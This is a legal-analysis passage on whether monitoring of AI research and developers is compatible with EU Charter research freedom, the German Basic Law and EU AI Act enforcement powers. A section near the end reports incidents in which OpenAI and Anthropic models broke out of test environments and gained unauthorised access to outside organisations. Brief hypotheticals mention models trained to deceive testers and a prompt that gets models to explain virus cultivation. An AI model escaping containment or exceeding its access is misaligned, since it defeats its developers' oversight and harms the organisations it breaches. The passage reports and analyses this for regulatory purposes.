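A monitoring law could place three different burdens on a university group that studies how AI models deceive the people testing them. The lightest would require the group to tell an authority that the project exists, when it starts and how much compute it uses. The group could start at once and publish whatever it liked. This requirement would hardly endanger its research, so a court might find no limitation of Article 13, or a slight one that early warning of dangerous projects would justify.

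The claim would be stronger if the form asked for hypotheses and expected findings, or if the authority published a list of "dangerous" projects. In its earlier judgment on Hungarian organisations with foreign funding, the Court objected that registration and disclosure duties had stigmatised them and created a climate of mistrust. Students and funders might likewise avoid a research group on such a list. A legislature could reduce the burden by letting a university file one return for all its projects, which would also respect the university's autonomy.

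Article 13 helps researchers most against mandatory review before work starts, because they cannot begin until an official agrees. Such review is not automatically unlawful, since EU law already requires authorisation before a clinical trial or an experiment on live animals, and few people regard those rules as an attack on science. But those reviews protect patients and animals from the experiment itself, while an AI review would often concern what a model might do later or how someone else might misuse it. These risks are more speculative, which gives the reviewer more room to refuse.

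The Hungarian case shows how a review could fail. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* (2020), a press release, explains that the treaty condition was arbitrary because meeting it depended decisively on the political will of the Hungarian authorities, and disproportionate because it applied indiscriminately, even to universities already operating in the country. These findings come from the part of the judgment on trade, but the Court also relied on them when it applied the Charter. An AI review would need published criteria, a deadline and an appeal to a court, and it should cover only projects with an identifiable danger. A review of every university project that uses machine learning would be very hard to defend. The state should also consider whether the university's own ethics committee could carry out the review, with an inspector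 checking its decisions.

The deadline matters more in AI than in many other fields. If approval takes eight months, the model in a doctoral student's proposal may be obsolete by then, so the delay can have much the same effect as a refusal.

A duty to disclose unpublished results raises the problem that Gillberg faced, except that the recipient would be the state instead of another researcher. Giving a regulator a confidential copy does not stop the group from publishing, but it may discourage the group from studying a model that a ministry uses if the ministry would see embarrassing results first. The state would have to explain why it needs the results before publication, and a specific risk, such as a method for disabling a model's safeguards, would be a much better reason than general curiosity. The law would also have to keep the results confidential, since a leak could deprive the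 researchers of credit for a discovery.

If the regulator could delay or prohibit publication, it would be restricting expression directly. The Strasbourg Court does not ban such prior restraints, but since *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991) it has required the most careful scrutiny of them. Company researchers and independent programmers have a stronger case here, because freedom of expression protects them whether or not Article 13 does.

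### What Article 13 adds to a privacy claim

If a law required a university to report only its chip use and the topic of each project, the researchers would struggle to show that the law interfered with their private lives or personal data. Article 13 would still apply, because the possible harm is to the research. The university could also complain in its own name, without finding a professor whose messages or files the state had read.

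Article 13 does not make the test for justification any stricter. Courts ask the same questions about legality, necessity and proportionality, and they have not had to define the essence of academic freedom. The article also does not give researchers a general right to secrecy. Privacy remains the better argument against interception or the storage of traffic data because it has decades of detailed case law behind it. Article 13 could support a request for special safeguards, like those journalists have, when an intelligence service searches for a researcher's email address. *Gillberg* makes that request harder, although the case concerned a refusal to hand over files, not surveillance.

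The protective duty could support some monitoring. If a foreign intelligence service were stealing a university's AI research or threatening its staff, the state could argue that it needed to know about the threat to protect the university. That might justify security advice and a duty to report incidents, but it would be a poor reason to supervise the research itself. Security vetting of individual researchers raises further problems.

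### The proposed European Research Area Act

The EU may soon legislate on the freedom of scientific research in more detail. The European Parliament asked for a law on it in January 2024, and the Commission adopted its proposal on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *ERA ACT*. The proposed European Research Area Act would set minimum standards for this freedom, with rights for researchers and matching obligations for public authorities and public research organisations.

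*The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026) describes the Act's main guarantees. Researchers could choose their own questions and methods, and could draw conclusions that the authorities dislike. They could also decide how and when to publish, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. Public authorities could not make research questions depend on political or ideological approval, and could restrict institutions' autonomy only where necessary in the public interest. The guarantees would not include a right to funding.

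Most of these protections would not affect a simple notification duty. The ban on political approval would be directly relevant to review before work starts, but a government would reply that it was checking safety, not ideology. That distinction is easy to draw for a model that might help someone make a virus, but harder for research on political persuasion by AI, where an official's view of the danger may depend on whom the model persuades. The freedom to choose when to publish would strengthen a challenge to compulsory delay, but not necessarily a challenge to a duty to report confidentially.

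Company researchers may gain less protection. The obligations the Commission describes fall on public bodies. Wyber expected that the Act would have to define research, and that definition could determine how much commercial AI work the Act covers.

The proposal is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council can both still change it. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement of 4 December from an association of research institutes, welcomes it as a starting point for their discussions. If they adopt it, the Act could also widen the Charter's reach. Kosta argues that EU legislation on research freedom could bring purely domestic disputes within the scope of EU law. A university could then invoke Article 13 against its own government's AI monitoring without finding a link to trade or free movement, which the Commission had to do in the CEU case.

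## What does the German Basic Law add?

An AI developer in Germany can also invoke the country's constitution, the Basic Law. Article 5(3) declares science, research and teaching free, and it gives the legislature no express power to limit them. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has reviewed two laws under this article that resemble proposals for monitoring AI, and it upheld both. One required researchers to report dangerous findings, and the other set up a public register of risky experiments. The Court has been stricter about the seizure of research data and secret surveillance.

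The Basic Law matters most when the German legislature acts on its own initiative. In two November 2019 decisions about old news reports online, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that it reviews German rules primarily against the Basic Law where EU law leaves member states a choice, and applies the Charter where EU law leaves them none. A purely German register of AI experiments would therefore have to satisfy Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, but the Court would apply the Charter to a reporting duty that the EU AI Act fully prescribes.

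### A freedom without a limitation clause

The Basic Law expressly permits restrictions on many rights. For instance, Parliament may limit the secrecy of telecommunications by statute if the statute is proportionate. Article 5(3), which protects freedom of research, contains no such permission. Research can be restricted only to protect another constitutional value, such as other people's life and health under Article 2(2), and the restriction must still rest on a statute and be proportionate.

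A ban on publishing a method for designing nerve agents with an AI model would easily meet this condition, because it protects life. A duty to report experiments only to help a ministry plan industrial policy might not meet it. But the constitution protects so many things that the condition excludes fewer purposes than it seems to. In its ruling on genetically modified crops, the Court accepted the property and occupational freedom of neighbouring farmers as reasons to restrict research. A competent ministry can usually connect its aim to a constitutional right, so proportionality will decide most disputes.

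The state's duty to protect life can also count in favour of dangerous research. During the controversy over bird flu experiments, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2013), Germany's national ethics council, heard evidence that this duty may limit work on how the virus could spread between people, but that the same work may help to prevent a pandemic. A team could make a similar argument for training a model to deceive its testers in order to learn how to catch such models.

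### Who counts as a scientist

In a 1973 case about voting rights on university boards in Lower Saxony, the Court defined science as any activity that is, in content and form, a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. Anyone who does such work, or wants to, can invoke freedom of science.

This definition does not depend on a university post, and German legal scholars generally extend it to industrial research if the researchers are independent enough. The civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2019) takes a similar view in a legal opinion on cooperation between public universities and private partners. The opinion does not require research to be published, but it excludes research that outsiders determine. A company team would probably qualify if it chose its own questions, but not if it only carried out instructions. A programmer at home qualifies if they work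 methodically towards an answer, so German law protects independent researchers more clearly than Article 13 of the Charter does so far.

The 1973 ruling also requires that professors keep a decisive influence over university decisions that directly concern research, according to the extract in *Der Streit um Mitbestimmung und Gruppenuniversität* (German History in Documents and Images). If a German state created university boards to approve AI projects, it probably could not let administrators and students outvote the professors.

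### The Hessian duty to report dangerous findings

In the 1970s, Hesse's University Act required everyone involved in research and teaching at the state's universities to consider the social consequences of scientific knowledge. It also required researchers to inform their faculty council or a central body of the university if they learned of results that could, in irresponsible hands, seriously endanger health, life or people's peaceful coexistence. Several academics challenged the Act before the Federal Constitutional Court.

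The Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld these rules in 1978 but interpreted them narrowly. Researchers had to consider only grave consequences for constitutionally protected values, not the general social usefulness of their work. The Court also reasoned that science serves the state and society best when it is free from ideas of social usefulness and political expediency. It repeated this idea in a later decision on universities and called science an area of autonomous responsibility, in principle free from outside control.

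Suppose a doctoral student discovers a short text that makes several AI models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A law requiring her to inform her faculty council would be very similar to the Hessian one, and the 1978 ruling would strongly support it. The ruling would give weaker support to a law requiring her to inform a ministry or the police instead, because a faculty council is part of the university's self-government. The government would then have to explain why her colleagues could not deal with the problem or pass on a warning themselves.

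The Hessian rule also applied only to results. The 1978 ruling doesn't cover companies or a duty to report planned experiments. Such a duty would affect the choice of questions and methods, which is close to the centre of academic freedom. The Hessian legislature also wrote that researchers "should" report, which in German statutes leaves room for exceptions. A law that punished every failure to report would interfere more, especially if researchers had to guess which findings counted as dangerous.

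### A public register of genetically modified crops

German law requires anyone who releases genetically modified organisms into the environment, even for an experiment, to notify a federal office at least three working days beforehand. Farmers who grow approved modified crops must notify the office at least three months before sowing. The office publishes the type of organism, its modified characteristics, and the location and size of the field. It keeps farmers' names and addresses in a closed part of the register, which it opens only to people who can show a justified interest. It deletes the data after 15 years.

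The government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged these rules and lost. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) agreed that the duty to notify affects academic freedom when the crop is part of a scientific project, because it changes the conditions under which researchers work. But it found that this restriction "does not carry great weight" and that the protection of health, property, occupational freedom and the environment justified it.

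The Court gave more weight to the effect on personal data, which it called a serious interference with the right to decide about one's own data. A neighbour can often tell who farms a field, so even the public entries can identify people, and anyone can copy the entries from the internet and combine them with other data. The Court still upheld the register, because the farmers' own conduct created the need for observation, the information concerned only their work, and most readers worldwide could not link a field to a person. It also accepted transparency as a legitimate aim in itself, since the public was debating whether to allow this technology at all.

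A register of AI experiments could copy much of this design. The public part might give a project's purpose and approximate compute, while the researchers' names stayed in a closed part. The research-freedom objection would probably fail if the team could start without waiting for a reply, as with a notification duty under Article 13 of the Charter.

The case for publishing exact locations is much weaker for AI. The Court rejected naming only the municipality because neighbouring farmers need to know which field might pollinate their crops. AI models don't affect neighbouring sites in this way, so an exact address would mainly help thieves. German opponents of genetic engineering had already destroyed fields before the register existed, but the Court said that the police must protect the farmers, and it saw no sign so far that the register had created a danger requiring further safeguards.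 An AI developer would have a better argument if it could show that hackers had used a public register to choose their targets.

Trade secrets would also cause more difficulty. The Court found none in the crop register, because fields are open to view and the characteristics of the organisms were already online. AI developers train their models in private, and competitors may want to know how their experiments are designed. The state could ask for such details confidentially, but it would need a separate reason to publish them.

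The ruling is most useful to a government when a danger is uncertain. Because scientists could not say conclusively what genetic engineering would do in the long run, the Court concluded that the legislature had a particular duty of care. It also noted that nobody may be able to retrieve an organism once it has spread. Supporters of AI monitoring make the same point about model files that anyone can copy. German law may therefore accept a register as a precaution against a danger that experts still dispute, although the Court of Justice in Luxembourg demands solid grounds for believing there is a threat before it allows general data retention. However, the duty of care rests partly on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects natural resources for future generations, so most AI laws would have to rely on the protection of life and health instead.

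The precedent also has a limited scope. The register covers organisms in the open environment, not work inside a closed laboratory. A comparable AI rule would apply to models developers were about to release, or perhaps to training runs with an identifiable danger. Because a state government brought the case, the Court reviewed the law in general and did not examine a particular experiment that registration had harmed.

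### Liability as an alternative to watching

The same judgment upheld strict liability rules. If modified plants pollinate a neighbour's crop and the neighbour can no longer sell it as organic, the person responsible may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law makes no exception for research, which Saxony-Anhalt argued could make field trials difficult or impossible for universities.

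The Court recognised that the fear of having to pay can influence which questions researchers ask and how they design experiments. It considered this effect acceptable and partly intended, because it would lead researchers to think about risks early and choose suitable sites. It weighed the public value of research, including research into the risks of the crops, against the possibility that an organism whose effects nobody yet understood would cause irreversible harm.

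A developer could argue that strict liability for AI experiments is a milder alternative to monitoring, because the state would learn nothing about the developer until something went wrong. This argument is persuasive for harms that a university or its insurer could pay for, such as a faulty program that shuts down a neighbouring firm's computers. It fails for a catastrophe, because no research group could pay the damages and money cannot compensate for thousands of deaths.

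### Seizing a researcher's records

The closest German case on seized research records concerned a project on Islamist radicalisation in prisons, which Mark Stemmler, a psychologist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, led from 2017 to 2020. Oberwittler (2023) recounts in *Statement on the Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Seizure of Research Documentation* that researchers interviewed prisoners, and that prosecutors seized audio files and transcripts for a criminal investigation. The prosecutors suspected one prisoner of belonging to a foreign terrorist organisation. The Higher Regional Court in Munich had approved a search of Stemmler's department.

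Stemmler complained that the seizure endangered this project and others like it, because people would withdraw from interviews or refuse to take part if they feared that the police might obtain the recordings (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). A chamber of three judges dismissed the complaint because it had arrived too late. But the judges also commented on the merits, and Verrel (2024) sums up the result in the title *Unzulässig, aber begründet* ("inadmissible, but well founded").

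The chamber explained that freedom of research protects the confidentiality of data that researchers collect for a project. According to the headings to the decision in Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), a court must weigh this confidentiality against the needs of effective criminal justice and consider how far research helps to prevent crime. This is sensible because, if nobody will speak to criminologists, the police may lose knowledge that would help them stop others from becoming terrorists, even if they gain evidence against one prisoner.

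The DFG, the research foundation that funded Stemmler's project, welcomed the decision as strengthening research freedom, but Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that important questions remain open. Steffan, Weinand and Horten (2024), in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht über die Freiheit der (kriminologischen) Forschung*, also point out that the judges rejected the complaint on formal grounds. Other courts will probably take the chamber's reasoning seriously, but it does not bind them as a ruling upholding the complaint would.

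The decision would help AI research most where researchers depend on confidential sources. For example, a university group might interview hackers about how they use language models to write malware. If prosecutors wanted the recordings, a judge would have to consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the police could get the evidence elsewhere, and whether a seizure would end this kind of research. In *Gillberg*, the Strasbourg Court was much less receptive to a professor who had also promised confidentiality, so an academic in Germany would do better to start with the Basic Law.

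Ordinary laboratory records, such as training logs, are different because they contain no promise to an interviewee, and seizing them would not frighten away future participants. Researchers could still object that the authorities took computers they needed for their work, or copied a whole server to find one file. A judge could address this by limiting the search and letting the researchers keep a copy. If the police suspected the AI developer personally of building a weapon, the developer's interest in confidentiality would seldom prevail.

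### Counting all surveillance together

An idea in German constitutional law could restrain AI monitoring even if each measure looked acceptable on its own. It comes from the Court's ruling of 2 March 2010 on data retention. About 35,000 people had challenged a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data for six months. The Court struck the law down because its rules on data security, permitted uses, transparency and legal protection were too weak. It accepted that six months of general storage could be constitutional in some form, though EU law has since been stricter, as *SpaceNet* showed.

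The Court added that the state must never record everything people do with their freedom, and it counted this prohibition as part of Germany's constitutional identity. The legislature must therefore consider existing data collections before it creates a new duty to store data regardless of suspicion. Each large collection limits how much more the state may collect. Lawyers call this assessment an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, roughly an overall account of surveillance.

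Suppose Germany already stored IP addresses and flight bookings, and then required data centres to record all their customers and universities to register AI projects. The government could argue that the register only requires a short form. An AI developer would reply that officials could combine it with the other records to see what she worked on, where she travelled and which internet connection she used. The Court would have to consider that combined effect. But it has never said how to add up such different intrusions, so a government will naturally argue that one more is permissible.

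A similar principle protects people whom the police investigate in several ways at once. In 2005 the Court upheld satellite tracking of a suspect's car, but it required the authorities to coordinate their measures so that they would not unknowingly build up total surveillance. If one agency tapped an AI researcher's phone while another tracked her chip purchases, a judge deciding on a third measure would need to know about both.

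Software that searches across police databases needs its own justification too. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) found that a Hessian rule on automated data analysis violated the right to decide about one's own data, and allowed it to remain in force only with restrictions and until 30 September 2023 at the latest. It also struck down a similar provision in Hamburg. The court reasoned that linking existing records can reveal new facts about people, and that both laws allowed this without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. If police wanted to find a secret AI project by comparing chip purchases, travel data and a research register, already holding all three would not be enough to justify the comparison.

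### Foreign intelligence and cyber threats

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitors communications abroad. Its legal advisers long assumed that the Basic Law did not protect foreigners in other countries from this monitoring. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it does, in a case brought mainly by foreign journalists. An AI researcher in India whose messages the BND intercepts can therefore invoke the secrecy of telecommunications before the Court, although proving the interception may be difficult.

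The Court allowed the BND to search foreign communications without suspecting anyone in particular, much as the Strasbourg Court did a year later. But it required the law to define the purposes of the searches, limit their volume, protect journalists and lawyers, and provide continuous independent oversight, partly by a court-like body. It also held that the BND may normally pass personal data to the police only to protect especially important interests, and only if there are specific signs of a danger or a crime. The BND therefore probably could not give an AI regulator the name of a researcher who had forgotten to register a small experiment.

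On 8 October 2024 the Court ruled on a power more relevant to AI. German law let the BND search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of international cyberattacks. The Court accepted that detecting such attacks is important enough to the public to justify searches without suspicion. But it found parts of the law unconstitutional because the law did not do enough to remove purely domestic messages, protect the private lives of people abroad, preserve records for later checks and ensure strong independent control. The power may remain in force, with conditions, until the end of 2026 at the latest.

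If someone abroad used an AI agent to attack German hospitals, that purpose would already cover the search. Secretly training a powerful model is not an attack, so the BND would need a new purpose in the law. The 2024 ruling suggests that the Court would consider adding one if parliament could describe a similarly grave danger. Parliament would find it difficult to describe "dangerous training" precisely enough to keep ordinary research out of the search.

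The protection is stronger when officials enter a person's device. In *Trojaner II* (2025), the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that secretly installing software to intercept ongoing messages interferes very seriously with both the secrecy of telecommunications and the right to the integrity of one's computer. It ruled out this method for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. If a legislature set a two-year maximum for training a model without a permit, it could not let the police install such software on a suspect's laptop to investigate that offence.

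### Ethics committees for dangerous research

German universities already have a lighter system for research that is open to misuse. After an international dispute over bird flu experiments in 2011, the DFG and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, created a joint committee to promote self-regulation. It encourages universities and institutes to set up local ethics committees (KEF in German), which advise researchers on risky projects. By September 2024, at least 122 such bodies advised more than 300 institutions, according to the joint committee's fifth report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024).

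The committees review work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies harmful to interests such as life, health, freedom or peaceful coexistence. They treat a project as "of concern" if others could misuse its results directly and the damage could be significant. Under the joint committee's model rules, researchers should ask for advice before starting such a project. The local committee then asks what the researchers want to achieve, whether the dangerous knowledge is already public, how easily someone could misuse it, and what harm might follow if nobody did the research. It may recommend safeguards or advise against the project, but the researcher normally decides.

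This system also covers AI. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe an experiment in which researchers took software meant to predict the toxicity of new medicines and used it to search for poisons. Within hours it identified thousands of highly toxic molecules, though most would still need laboratory tests to show whether they worked as weapons. Members of the joint committee later used this case to rehearse an ethics review.

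The joint committee's surveys counted at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, nine of which received a completely negative opinion. In 2022 and 2023, the local committees reported at least 30 projects. They approved seven without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. One committee wanted to see risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens again before publication. Both rejections concerned military links. One project amounted to cooperation on arms, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with the military. Only two of the 30 projects came from computer science, although the respondents gave no subject for half of them.

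These figures probably understate the work, since only 72 of the 142 contact persons answered the latest survey. They also cannot show whether the system prevents harm. Nobody knows how many risky projects never reached a committee, and on average the contact persons thought fewer than half the people at their institutions knew about the committee there. Reviews took between one week and three months.

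Participation in research ethics review is partly voluntary. The higher education laws of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein require universities to involve research ethics committees, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) asks applicants for an explanation if it sees a direct risk of serious misuse. The committees cannot search offices or fine professors. Almost all participating institutions are academic, so the system does not cover most companies that train large models.

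A university that challenged compulsory state review of AI research could argue that its ethics committee is a less restrictive measure. The government could answer that advice is less effective than a binding decision, and the low awareness of the committees would support that answer. The answer would still be weak for most university research, because the government could first make consultation compulsory and pay for more AI experts on the committees. It would be stronger if a project could directly help someone make a weapon, or if a researcher had ignored a committee's warning.

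The Leopoldina reports that the joint committee's mandate now runs until 2030. In December 2025 the federal research ministry, the state ministries and the main science organisations agreed on the outlines of a national platform for research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. ATHENE's *Research and Knowledge Security* (2026), voluntary guidance from a national cybersecurity research centre, covers espionage, leaks of knowledge with military uses, and cyberattacks. The platform and the guidance aim largely to protect research from outsiders. A laboratory could follow all that advice and still create a dangerous model itself, so the ethics committees would remain the place to discuss whether an experiment should go ahead.

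## Would supervision of AI companies and their models pass?

Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had special duties since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It exercises these powers through its AI Office.

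Most of these powers would probably survive a human-rights challenge, because they concern a commercial product and the company can contest the Commission's decisions in court. But the Commission could use one of these powers unlawfully, for example by demanding every message a company's staff had sent.

### From notification to fines

The Act changed shortly before enforcement began. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Among other changes, they postpone duties for high-risk AI systems and add new prohibited practices. The wording of the articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines did not change.

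A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and this is usually their first contact. The Act then treats the model as posing a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under the Commission's text of Article 52, the company may attach arguments that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject them and can also designate models on its own initiative. Six months after such a designation, the company may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A threshold based on compute will sometimes catch a harmless model, so this chance to object makes the duty easier to defend as proportionate.

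The company must also document its work. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These records mostly describe a product, so they reveal little about anyone's private life.

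The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a company's compliance without reliable information about its models.

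In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. By analogy, the Commission could ask an AI company when a model left its test environment, but could not require the company to explain why it had broken the law.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may request access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including source code.

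Detailed rules followed in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to extend to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for all the access to the model that the company's own employees have, and more. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a company can argue that a request goes too far. For example, if the Commission only wants to know whether a chatbot explains how to make a poison, it can usually ask the chatbot and doesn't need the weights.

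The Commission's power to make the company switch off any logs of its access may cause trouble. The power extends only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and it is understandable, because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. But if the weights later leaked, the company would have no record of its own showing what the evaluators had copied. A court would probably expect the Commission to keep a reliable record instead.

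The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where necessary and appropriate. A company can avoid further action by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Refusing to provide information or access is enough for a fine, even if the model turns out to be safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Court can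 also review any other Commission decision under the Act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

The weakest point in this system is probably the Commission's power to act before any of these steps. The July regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. The Commission based the regulation on provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 93 refers only to "requesting" restrictions. A company could argue that the Parliament and the Council never created a power to block a model immediately, so such an order is not "provided for by law" as the Charter requires. The Commission would reply that a power to seek withdrawal is of little use if the harm happens first.

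### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents led to the first enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

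*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews did. The Commission had also convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

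On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected EU-based organisations. As of 6 December, it had not announced any finding against either company.

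The Commission has so far tried voluntary cooperation before using compulsion, and it has asked about specific incidents that the companies themselves disclosed. Both choices should help it in court, where it could easily show that it had considered a less intrusive measure.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and some lawyers think it does not. They rely on the research exemption in Article 2(8). The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it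 on the market.

If a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the activity did not take place before the model reached the market, so the exemption fits much better if the model was new. A new version of an existing model falls between these cases, and the companies and the Commission could easily disagree about whether it is a separate model.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act offers some support for this, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The duty to address development risks would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption in Article 2(8) covers "any" testing, and a court may hesitate to read an exception into such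 broad wording. The two provisions are compatible if the duty to assess risks from past development begins only when the company brings the model to market.

Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent that escapes by accident and hacks an outside company has reached the real world, but its escape does not fit this definition well.

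Companies that use a powerful model only internally cannot be sure of an exemption either. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models. A company that used an unreleased model to write the code for its chatbot might therefore fall under the Act, although some internal experiments are hard to describe as "putting into service".

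Universities can also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow. If a university trains a model to study translation and later lets a publisher build a product on it, the project has acquired a second purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions often fail to account for how AI researchers work.

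The dispute matters for human rights because an interference needs a legal basis. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission has no power under the Act to fine a company for how it ran them. If the answer is unclear, the company can also argue that it could not have foreseen a fine. The Commission should still be able to ask for basic facts that help establish whether the exemption applies, such as the date of the test and the version of the model, because otherwise a company could end any inquiry by calling its work research.

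The EU legislature chose to include the exemption, which the Charter does not require. The EU could amend the Act to cover all internal testing of the most powerful models. Developers could then challenge the new duty under Article 13, but a requirement to report escaped agents would be easy to justify after incidents like these.

### Can inspectors walk in?

Articles 91 to 93 do not mention visits to a company's offices. But Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission can use market surveillance authorities' power to inspect sites when the same company provides both a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. EU inspectors have no authority to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, but they could visit a developer in Paris or a European branch office. A future monitoring law could go much further, for example by requiring the full-time auditors that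 Scher describes.

A company can object to such visits in its own name. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), officials investigating collusion in road building entered the premises of 56 companies on the same day in 1985 and seized several thousand documents. French law at the time did not require a judge's approval. The Strasbourg Court held that the right to respect for one's "home", in Article 8 of the Convention, can protect a company's offices. It found a violation because the officials' powers were very wide and subject to too few safeguards. It also suggested that states may have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with someone's house.

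The Court of Justice took account of that ruling six months later in *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission suspected a French starch producer of joining a cartel and wanted to inspect its offices, and it needed a French judge to authorise the use of force in case the company resisted. The Court held that the judge must check that the measure is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To allow that check, the Commission must explain what it suspects, why it has reasonable grounds and what it hopes to find. The judge cannot demand the Commission's whole file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary, since only the EU courts can review the Commission's decision to inspect.

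This would allow the Commission to inspect an AI company that it reasonably suspected of hiding a serious incident, but not to search every AI start-up in a city to see what it might find. The Commission would also have to explain why requesting documents would not be enough. A risk that the company would delete its logs would be a good reason.

The Strasbourg Court requires clear limits on routine inspections too. *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned tax inspectors whose own superiors had authorised them to visit businesses and to examine and copy accounts and other records. The Court found that Italian law gave the authorities practically unlimited discretion over when to inspect and what to demand, and that businesses had no effective way to have an inspection reviewed. It told Italy to change its law, including by adding safeguards against indiscriminate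 access to documents unrelated to the inspection, or at least against their retention and use.

This judgment is the most useful for a legislature that wants permanent auditors in AI laboratories. Preventing tax evasion is an ordinary and legitimate aim, and the inspectors did not need to suspect a crime, but the law still failed. A statute that let an auditor "examine any activity relevant to AI safety" would probably fail for the same reason. The statute would need to list the records and meetings open to the auditor, and let the company contest a particular demand without waiting for a fine. It could allow regular visits without suspicion, as in other dangerous industries, if it confined them to matters such as model tests, security and the use of compute.

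### Trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business

An AI company's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods. Under Article 78 of the Act, everyone involved in applying it must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. The authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must protect that data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it.

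Trade secrecy therefore limits what a supervisor may do with information more than what it may see. In *Varec* (2008), a dispute over a Belgian contract for tank parts, the Court of Justice similarly held that a body reviewing the contract must be able to examine a company's business secrets but may have to withhold them from a competitor. The July regulation follows this approach for investigations of AI companies. Outside lawyers and technical experts may normally see the full file but may not pass its contents to the company that hired them.

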